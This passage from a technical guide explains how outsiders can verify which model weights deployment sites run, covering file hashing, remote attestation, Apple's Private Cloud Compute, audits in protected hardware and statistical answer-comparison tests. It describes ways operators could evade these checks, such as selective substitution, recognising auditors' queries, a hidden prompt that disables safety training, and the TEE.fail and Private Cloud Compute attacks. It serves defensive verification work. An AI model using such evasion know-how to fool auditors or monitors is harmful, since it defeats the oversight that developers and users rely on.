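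This digest differs from the file's ordinary SHA-256 digest because it covers the top of the tree, the file's size and the settings used to build the tree. The developer would have to publish this digest for each of the 80 files and specify the settings, or the site could compute the digests itself right after its download check.

fs-verity doesn't stop someone from deleting a protected file and putting an unprotected one with the same name in its place. Copying a file also removes the protection. The program that loads the weights therefore has to confirm that each file is protected and has the expected digest. Linux can also enforce this with a system-wide policy.

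Neither feature suits weights that bypass the CPU on their way to GPU memory. If a program requests direct access to a file protected by fs-verity, Linux uses ordinary reads instead, so the site would lose some of the speed it wanted. Neither feature checks data again after it reaches main memory. The kernel keeps recently read blocks there, and a program can reread them without another check.

### What Sentry protects against

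Sentry, a system by Gan and Ghodsi that hashes weights on a GPU, is meant to detect any change made before the weights reach GPU memory. An attacker could make such a change by intercepting a transfer, breaking into a model hub or altering files on the site's own disk.

Gan and Ghodsi assume that the developer and the site run the signing and checking software securely, and that the site can reliably link each public key to its owner. Under these assumptions, Sentry doesn't protect against an operator who skips the check, an intruder who replaces the checking program, or someone who changes the weights in GPU memory after the check. It also accepts harmful weights that the developer has signed. Gan and Ghodsi suggest using protected areas on the GPU to reduce the need to trust the site. Other accelerators, such as TPUs, still need a check on the CPU.

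### Memory faults after loading

A hardware fault can flip a bit of the weights while they are in memory, and the effect depends on which bit flips. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, flipping the lowest bit of a weight of 0.5 changes it to about 0.504, which would rarely matter. Flipping the highest bit of its exponent changes the weight to about 1.7 × 10^38, which would probably make the model's answers useless.

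Data-centre memory usually corrects single flipped bits, but it can't correct every larger fault or detect a software bug that writes to the wrong place. These errors can corrupt the loaded weights while the files on disk stay correct, so the site has to hash the weights in GPU memory at regular intervals and reload them if the digest has changed.

If the site checks its copy every six hours, a lasting fault goes unnoticed for three hours on average and six hours at most, plus the time the check takes. The site should log every check, since any answer the model gave after the last check that passed could be wrong. Regular checks are less effective against an attacker who controls the machine, because the attacker could restore the original weights just before each check.

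### A sample policy for the 12 sites

The sites could adopt a policy like this one, with time limits that suit their work:

1. Download: The site verifies the signed manifest and all 80 weight files, turns on fs-verity for each file and records the resulting digests.
2. Admission: The site accepts only images and weights requested by digest. They need the developer's signature and a current PASSED statement from the reviewer, and the start-up settings must match the manifest.
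3. Loading: The model server confirms the fs-verity digests, then hashes the weights in GPU memory. It answers no requests until both checks succeed.
4. Rechecking: The server hashes the weights in memory every six hours and reloads them after a mismatch. After a second mismatch within a month, the site takes the machine out of service for testing.
5. Unreachable verifier: The site refuses new Pods. Existing servers may continue for up to 24 hours.
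6. Exceptions: An exception names one digest, a reason, a responsible person and an expiry date no more than 30 days away. It may cover supporting programs, such as monitoring tools, but never the model server or its weights.
7. Emergency override: Two people who did not request the job can together allow one digest for up to four hours if the verifier is unreachable. They cannot override a mismatched digest, a missing review or a withdrawn review. The site informs the developer and the reviewer within a day.
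8. Records: The site logs every refusal, exception and override on a separate system and keeps the entries for two years.

The exceptions have to be this narrow because the tools allow much broader ones. Sigstore's controller can accept every image from a given registry without checking signatures. Kyverno's separate "PolicyException" lets users bypass a rule without editing it, so an auditor who reads only the rules could miss the exception.

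To prepare for emergencies, the site should keep verified copies of the current version and the last approved one, with digests that the API server can check by itself. Staff could then restart the model during most outages without an override.

A refusal message such as "image must be signed" tells the operator what went wrong, but an investigator needs more detail:

```
time            14 July 2026, 09:12 UTC
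site            site 7
requested by    k.moran
image           lab/model-server:1.4
digest found    sha256:b7e2...50cd
approved        sha256:94a0...ea1a
failed rule     safety evaluation required (rule version 12)
reason          no statement names this digest
outcome         refused, no override requested
```

The record includes both the tag and the digest, because someone may move the tag again before the investigation starts. Sites should also send these records to the developer. If five sites report the same unknown digest on the same morning, someone has probably moved the tag or broken into the registry, while a report from one site suggests a local mistake or an attack on that site.

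## How can an outsider confirm what a site is running?

A site runs all its checks on its own machines and sends the developer the results as log entries, which its staff could have faked. An intruder who controls a machine can also replace the program that computes the digests, in which case the staff will unknowingly report false results.

An outsider who doesn't want to rely on the site's word can ask for evidence signed by the hardware, compare the model's answers with those of a reference copy, or inspect some of the machines.

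### Remote attestation step by step

In a trusted execution environment, the processor isolates a program from everything else on the machine, including the operator's software. On servers, the environment is usually a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts. NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs have a similar mode. Remote attestation lets an outsider check what software such a machine has loaded.

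The record begins at start-up. As each component loads, the machine hashes it and adds the digest to a register in the processor. Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview* describes Intel's version, TDX, which has one register for the initial state of the virtual machine and others for whatever loads later. Each later register combines the new digest with its previous value:

```
R1 = H(R0, H(firmware))
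R2 = H(R1, H(kernel))
R3 = H(R2, H(settings))
```

Software can add to these registers but can't set them to a chosen value. If an intruder replaces the kernel, R2 and R3 change, and the malicious kernel has no practical way to restore the expected values.

Suppose the developer in the 12-site example wants to check a machine at site 7. The machine has already created a key pair inside its protected memory.

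1. The developer sends the machine a fresh random number, called a challenge.
2. The processor writes a report with the register values, the challenge and a hash of the machine's public key. It signs the report with a key that the operator can't extract.
3. The developer checks this signature by following a chain of certificates to the manufacturer's root certificate.
4. The developer compares the challenge with the one sent and the register values with the published ones.
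5. The developer opens an encrypted connection and confirms that the other end has the private key that belongs to the public key in the report.

Without the challenge, the site could save a good report, install different software and keep sending the old report. If the last step were omitted, the site could still forward the challenge to a correctly configured machine and return that machine's report while using a different machine to answer the developer's questions.

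The published values have to come from someone who loaded or rebuilt the reviewed image and recorded the result. Wilde and colleagues found that most deployments can't offer outsiders this because their software doesn't rebuild identically. In the 12-site example, the reviewer could add the expected register values to her signed statement.

The report also includes the version of the processor's firmware. Cohere's *Verifying deployment*, the AI company's guide for customers, explains that outdated firmware produces a warning rather than a failure, because the missing fixes may not matter. A site's customers need to decide in advance which warnings they will accept, since a known flaw in the firmware could let an operator get around the protection.

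### How the weights' digest enters the measurement

The start-up measurement doesn't cover the weights, because the machine reads them from disk later. Tinfoil (2026), a company that serves AI models from protected hardware, gets around this by measuring the expected digest of the weights together with the software that enforces it.

Tinfoil first packs the weights into a read-only disk image and computes the top digest of its hash tree. This digest goes into a settings file, which also lists the container images. The digest of the settings file then goes into the kernel command line, a list of options that the operating system receives when it starts. The processor measures the command line, so the signed report depends on every weight:

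```
weights -> top of hash tree -> settings file -> command line -> report
```

As the model server reads the weights, dm-verity, the Linux feature described earlier, rejects any block that doesn't match the tree.

Tinfoil found that on fast storage, these checks add about 80% to the time it takes to load a model that is not already in memory. A 40-second load of the 400 GB model would take 72 seconds. The model runs at full speed once it is in GPU memory. Tinfoil took 13 minutes and 25 seconds to pack Kimi K2, a 554 GB model, and each version needs to be packed only once.

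For a public model, anyone can download the same files, pack them the same way and compare the digest with the one in the report. If the weights are secret, outsiders can check only whether the digest stays the same over time. They need a signed statement from the reviewer to know that it belongs to the reviewed version.

### What Tinfoil's users check

Tinfoil's *Attestation architecture* describes the checks that Tinfoil's software runs on the user's computer before sending a question. The software verifies the hardware report and compares its measurements with those that Tinfoil's automated release job recorded in Sigstore's public log. It then confirms that the encrypted connection ends inside the machine that produced the report.

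That machine is a router, which forwards questions to the servers that run the models. The router verifies each server in the same way, repeats the check periodically, and stops using any server that fails. A list inside the router program links each model to the repository where Tinfoil publishes its releases. Tinfoil can't change the list without changing the router's measurement, which users would notice. Each server also checks its GPUs at startup, and shuts down if any of them isn't in protected mode.

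These checks show that the servers run what Tinfoil released. The router accepts each model's latest release, so Tinfoil could publish a release with different weights and the router would use it, although the log would show the change. A user who wants the reviewed version therefore has to compare the weights' digest with the reviewer's statement, and do so again for each new release.

### Withholding the decryption key

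A developer with secret weights can make attestation a condition for running the model. The developer encrypts the weights before sending them to the 12 sites and keeps the key on its own server. When a machine at a site starts, it requests the key. The developer's server sends a challenge, checks the report and, if everything matches, encrypts the key so that only that machine can read it. Tinfoil offers this arrangement to customers who want to hide their weights from Tinfoil as well.

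A machine with an altered image or different start-up settings never receives the key, so it cannot load the model. A log review could only reveal the problem after the model had loaded.

The key server has to be reliable, because no machine can restart the model without it. If the reviewer withdraws her approval, the developer can refuse all new requests for the key, but this doesn't stop machines that are already running the model. To stop them within a day, the approved software could request permission from the key server daily and shut down if it gets none. However, a day-long outage of the key server would then stop every site.

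### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple uses attestation on a much larger scale. Some AI features on iPhones, iPads and Macs need models too large to run on the device, so the device sends the request to Apple's servers. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the system the company introduced in 2024 to handle these requests without letting anyone at Apple read them.

The servers can run only code that Apple has signed, and the attestation report covers all of it. Apple enters the measurements of every production release in a public log that outsiders can check for deletions. Before a device sends a request, it looks for the server's measurements in the log and encrypts the request so that only servers with a matching release can read it. Apple could still write software to spy on one user, but the user's device would not send requests to a server running that software unless Apple had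 also logged the software's measurements.

Apple promises to publish each software image within 90 days of the log entry, or sooner if the related software updates come out before then. Before publication, devices may trust a release that outside researchers can't examine. The log preserves the evidence, so researchers could discover a bad release later, but by then it may have processed users' data.

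In June 2026, Apple extended the system to Google's data centres. This is close to the 12-site example because one company now runs software approved by another. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple still decides which software its devices trust and keeps a record, verifiable with a public key, of every Google machine in the system. For components that could leak users' data, the evidence must come from chips made by at least two independent companies. Apple said it would phase in the full protections over the summer preview.

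In *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) give Google's account of the machines, which use Intel processors with TDX, NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. Apple and Google also wrote open-source software for the layer beneath the virtual machines so that researchers can inspect it.

Google runs a similar service, Private AI Compute, for its own Gemini models. An external auditor checked the design for the first release, and Google says it plans deeper independent verification. An auditor's opinion of a design is weaker evidence than a report that anyone can compare with a public log, because the running system may differ from the design.

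Apple built its system to protect privacy, and Apple alone decides which releases go into the log. A developer could use the same design to enforce reviews by requiring the reviewer's signature on each log entry.

### Evaluations inside protected hardware

Attestation also helps evaluators who can't tell which model they tested because they can't get a copy of the weights. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), the developer and the auditor load the model, the test code and the test data into a trusted execution environment. The machine runs the tests and signs the results, which go into a public registry. Users can later check that they are talking to the model that passed. The researchers built a prototype and ran common benchmarks on Llama 3.1.

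In 2026, Pour Demain, a policy think tank in Brussels, ran a larger test on Tinfoil's platform, described in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026). The model, GLM-5.1, has about 744 billion parameters and ran on eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs. The auditor could look at the model's internal calculations while it ran, but only approved results could leave the machine. The developer didn't have to see the auditor's test questions.

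Protected mode made this evaluation 33% to 38% slower, compared with about 5% to 7% for ordinary use. The difference arises mainly because the inspection tool has to turn off a shortcut. A server normally records the long series of instructions for producing a word and replays it on the GPU with one command. Without this shortcut, the CPU sends each instruction separately, and protected mode has to encrypt all of this traffic. Pour Demain confirmed this by turning off the shortcut without the tool, which alone caused a 33% slowdown in protected mode.

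Turning off the shortcut slowed even an unprotected machine, from 0.45 to 1.59 seconds in one test. Secrecy therefore added less time than the inspection did. McCann-Sayles and Verma published these figures on the blog of Tinfoil, which sells the platform, so independent replication would be useful.

In the 12-site example, each site's hardware report should then contain the same weights' digest as the auditor's.

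### What attestation can miss

Attested software can still have security flaws. In July 2026, *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), by the security company Sentry, disclosed one in Apple's Private Cloud Compute, and Apple paid $150,000 for the finding. (The company is unrelated to Gan and Ghodsi's GPU hashing system, also called Sentry.) Belfiore (2026), in *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple*, reports that Sentry's founder exploited a faulty start-up check to write files with the highest privileges, then redirected data related to AI requests to his own machine. A hardware report can correctly identify a release that contains such a flaw, and a start-up measurement can't show what an attacker does to the machine afterwards.

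The operator also has physical access to the hardware. In October 2025, university researchers published TEE.fail, an attack on Intel and AMD servers with current DDR5 memory. They attached a device to the memory connections, recorded the encrypted traffic and worked out secret keys, including those the processors use to sign reports. The equipment cost less than $1,000. Someone with a signing key can forge a report for any software. The attack matters a great deal if the site's own staff might be dishonest, but changes little for a developer who worries only about remote intruders.

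To guard against physical attacks, Apple photographs its servers' components in high resolution at the factory, then seals each server and activates a tamper switch. When the servers arrive, staff check them again while an outside observer watches. Apple also had the accounting firm Ernst & Young examine its controls over this process for the year to April 2026 (Apple, 2026). Few developers could arrange anything similar at 12 independent sites, but a developer could require locked cabinets, cameras and unannounced visits.

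All attestation depends on the chip manufacturer. If a mistake or government pressure led Intel, AMD or NVIDIA to certify a key that wasn't inside a genuine chip, reports signed with that key would pass every check. Requiring evidence from two manufacturers, as Apple does for some components, means a single bad certificate isn't enough to pass verification.

How much protection slows a server depends on how busy the server is. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on one NVIDIA H100 GPU with and without protection. Protection reduced total output by 15% when the server handled one request at a time and by 3% when it handled 64 at once. It also made users wait 9% to 16% longer for the first word.

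An attested connection also leaves the user with no way to prove later which model produced a saved answer. In *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, an individual draft that expired on 2 October 2026, Sharif (2026) proposed that the server sign every answer together with the digests of the question and the weights. The proposal includes a hardware report that links the signing key to the model. Without that link, the signature would show only what the provider claims to have run.

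### Comparing answers with a reference copy

If a site has no suitable hardware, an outsider can still ask the model questions and study the answers. A model picks its words partly at random, so it gives different answers to the same question, and comparing them requires statistics. Cai and colleagues found that even with the randomness turned off, answers from commercial providers never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copy of the model across 100 questions.

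Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, developed a test for anyone who has a trusted copy of the model. In the 12-site example, the developer could apply it to site 7 as follows:

1. The developer sends the site 100 ordinary questions and gets one answer to each.
2. The developer's own copy answers each question 100 times.
3. A program gives every answer a score based on how unusual its words are according to the developer's copy.
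4. For each question, the program works out where the site's score falls among the 100 reference scores. If it is higher than 37 of them, its rank is 0.37.
5. The program tests whether the 100 ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If both copies are the same, every rank is equally likely, so about ten of the 100 should fall between 0 and 0.1, another ten between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on. A different model tends to produce too many high or low ranks. With the n ranks sorted from lowest to highest, the program measures the unevenness as

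ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r(i)]²

where r(i) is the rank in position i and the sum runs over all n ranks. For example, four ranks of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 give 0.02. Ranks of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give 0.61. Evenly distributed ranks exceed roughly 0.46 only 5% of the time, so the second set would raise an alarm.

Zhu and colleagues tested models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and simulated a provider that uses a different version for anywhere from none to all of its answers. They summarised the detection rate over this range as a number from 0 to 1. A useless test that raised an alarm 5% of the time, whatever the provider did, would score 0.05. The table also includes an older method, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the text of the answers directly. Both methods used 100 answers from the provider.

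| What the provider changed | Rank test | MMD |
|---|---|---|
| Added a hidden prompt that disables safety training | 0.86–0.90 | 0.75–0.82 |
| Quantised the weights to 4 bits | 0.39–0.64 | 0.21–0.63 |
| Quantised the weights to 8 bits | 0.05–0.13 | 0.04–0.16 |

Hidden prompts were easy to find. For two of the three models, the 8-bit results were hardly better than the useless test. The rank test also detected models that Zhu and colleagues had trained further on only 500 examples, even after a single pass.

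Other methods are worse at detecting small changes. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers on 10,000 answers from each version of a model to tell 8-bit copies from originals. Their accuracy was between 48% and 52%, about the same as guessing, although similar classifiers can tell unrelated models apart 98% of the time. Asking a model for its name reveals at most its family, and the operator can instruct it to give another name. Benchmark scores barely change. The 8-bit version of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 77.8% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and the original scored 78.2%.

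### False alarms

Zhu and colleagues also ran the rank test on live services. It raised an alarm in 96% of trials for Llama 3.2 at the provider Nebius and 99% at Novita. Those services clearly answered differently from the reference copy, but the test can't identify the cause, which could be quantisation, another chat template or different serving software.

The MMD test flagged a Mistral model at Hugging Face in every trial because each answer was missing a space at the start. After the researchers restored the space, the test flagged the model in 21% of trials. Even before that fix, the rank test never flagged it in more than 19%, because that test depends on word choice rather than the position of each character.

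A change of hardware alone can also cause alarms. When the same model ran on a different type of NVIDIA GPU, the rank test raised an alarm in 6% to 9% of trials and MMD in 8% to 14%, although the researchers had set both tests for a 5% false-alarm rate.

Testing more sites makes a false alarm more likely. If all 12 sites are honest and each test has a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in a round of tests is 1 − 0.95^12, or 46%. With a 9% false alarm rate, the chance is 68%. The developer should therefore treat a single alarm as a reason to repeat the test with new questions, and should first measure the false alarm rate on a trusted machine with the same hardware as the site's.

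### Selective substitution

A provider can make detection much harder by using the other model for only some requests. Cai and colleagues tested MMD on a large Llama model and its 8-bit version. When 20% of the answers came from the 8-bit version, the detection rate fell to about 5%, the same as the false alarm rate.

Asking more questions helps detect a site that uses another model for only some of its answers, but the number needed rises quickly as that share falls. As a rule of thumb, if a fraction q of the answers comes from the other model, the average difference shrinks to q times its original size, and the test needs about 1/q² times as many answers. A test that needs 100 answers to detect a full replacement would need about 2,500 if 20% of the answers came from the other model, and about 40,000 if 5% did.

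The provider can also choose which requests get the reviewed model. It could recognise an auditor's account or the questions from a well-known benchmark, and use the reviewed model only for those. Auditors can make this harder by asking ordinary questions from ordinary accounts. The rank test was designed to be hard for a provider to recognise and uses each question only once, while MMD repeats questions, which a provider could notice. But Zhu and colleagues did not try the rank test against a provider that knows how it works and uses the reviewed model for the questions most likely to reveal the substitution.

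Apple's system reduces this risk by hiding who sent each request. A relay run by another company conceals the device's network address, and the request contains nothing that identifies the user. The operator therefore cannot pick out one user's requests to treat them differently.

### Log-probability checks

Some services return log probabilities along with the answer. These are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the words it chose, and they contain far more information than the words alone. An auditor with a reference copy of the reviewed model can run the same text through it and compare the values word by word. If the reviewed model gives the next word a probability of 0.62 and a quantised copy gives it 0.58, both will usually produce the same word, but the log probabilities will be −0.48 and −0.54.

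It is hard to decide how large a difference is suspicious. Cai and colleagues compared one model's log probabilities across two types of GPU and different serving software, and found that they varied even in this controlled setting. A busy server also processes many requests together, which can shift the values further. Cai and colleagues consider comparing log probabilities the strongest test that needs no special hardware, but still not accurate enough. They report no detection or false alarm rates for it, so it is unclear how much better it is than the rank test.

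Providers can prevent the check by not returning log probabilities. In March 2025, OpenAI and DeepSeek returned them for the 20 most likely words at each position, while Anthropic and Amazon's Bedrock service returned none. In the 12-site example, the developer's contracts could require the sites to return them.

### Moonshot's vendor verifier

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that developed Kimi K2, took a more practical approach in 2025 with its K2 Vendor Verifier. Moonshot had published the model's weights, so many other companies offered it, and users noticed that some versions were worse at calling tools (asking other programs to search, calculate or edit files). The verifier sends the same requests to each provider and to Moonshot's own service. It checks how often each provider's version calls a tool in the same situations as Moonshot's, and counts the calls that don't fit the tool's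 required format, such as those containing text where the tool expects a number.

This test measures something customers care about, and a provider can use the results to fix its service. It is weaker as evidence of which weights the provider runs. A bug in the software that reads the model's tool calls could make the correct weights fail, and a quantised copy could pass if it still calls tools well. A provider could also recognise the published requests and send them to a better copy. Since the comparison is with Moonshot's own service, it doesn't show whether that service runs the published weights.

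### Inspecting machines at random

An inspector can also choose machines at random and examine each one, for example by requesting a hardware report or by hashing the weights with the inspector's own equipment. Suppose site 7 has 100 machines, three of them run another copy, and the inspector examines 20. The probability that all three escape is

P(miss) = (80 × 79 × 78) / (100 × 99 × 98) ≈ 0.508

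The first altered machine has 80 chances in 100 of being among those that the inspector skips. If it is, the second has 79 chances in 99, and the third has 78 in 98. The inspector therefore finds at least one altered machine with a probability of about 49%. The result depends heavily on how many machines run another copy:

| Machines inspected | 1 of 100 altered | 3 of 100 altered | 10 of 100 altered |
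|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 27% | 67% |
| 20 | 20% | 49% | 90% |
| 50 | 50% | 88% | 99.9% |

The inspector would have to examine 63 machines to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of three altered ones. Alternatively, the inspector could check 20 machines a day, drawn at random from the full set each time, and would have a 97% chance of finding at least one after five days. This takes 100 inspections instead of 63, but the later visits can also catch changes that the site makes during the week.

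The calculation assumes that every inspection recognises an altered copy and that the site can't predict which machines will be inspected. If staff learn the list an hour in advance, they can reload the reviewed version on those machines, and the inspector will find nothing. The inspector should therefore pick the machines at random on the spot and start immediately.

The list of machines also has to be complete. A site could leave three machines off the list and send some users' requests to them, and inspecting all 100 listed machines would not reveal it. Apple's record of all the Google machines in its system addresses this, because users' devices send nothing to a machine that isn't approved. A developer without such a record can compare the list with the site's purchase records, electricity use and network traffic.
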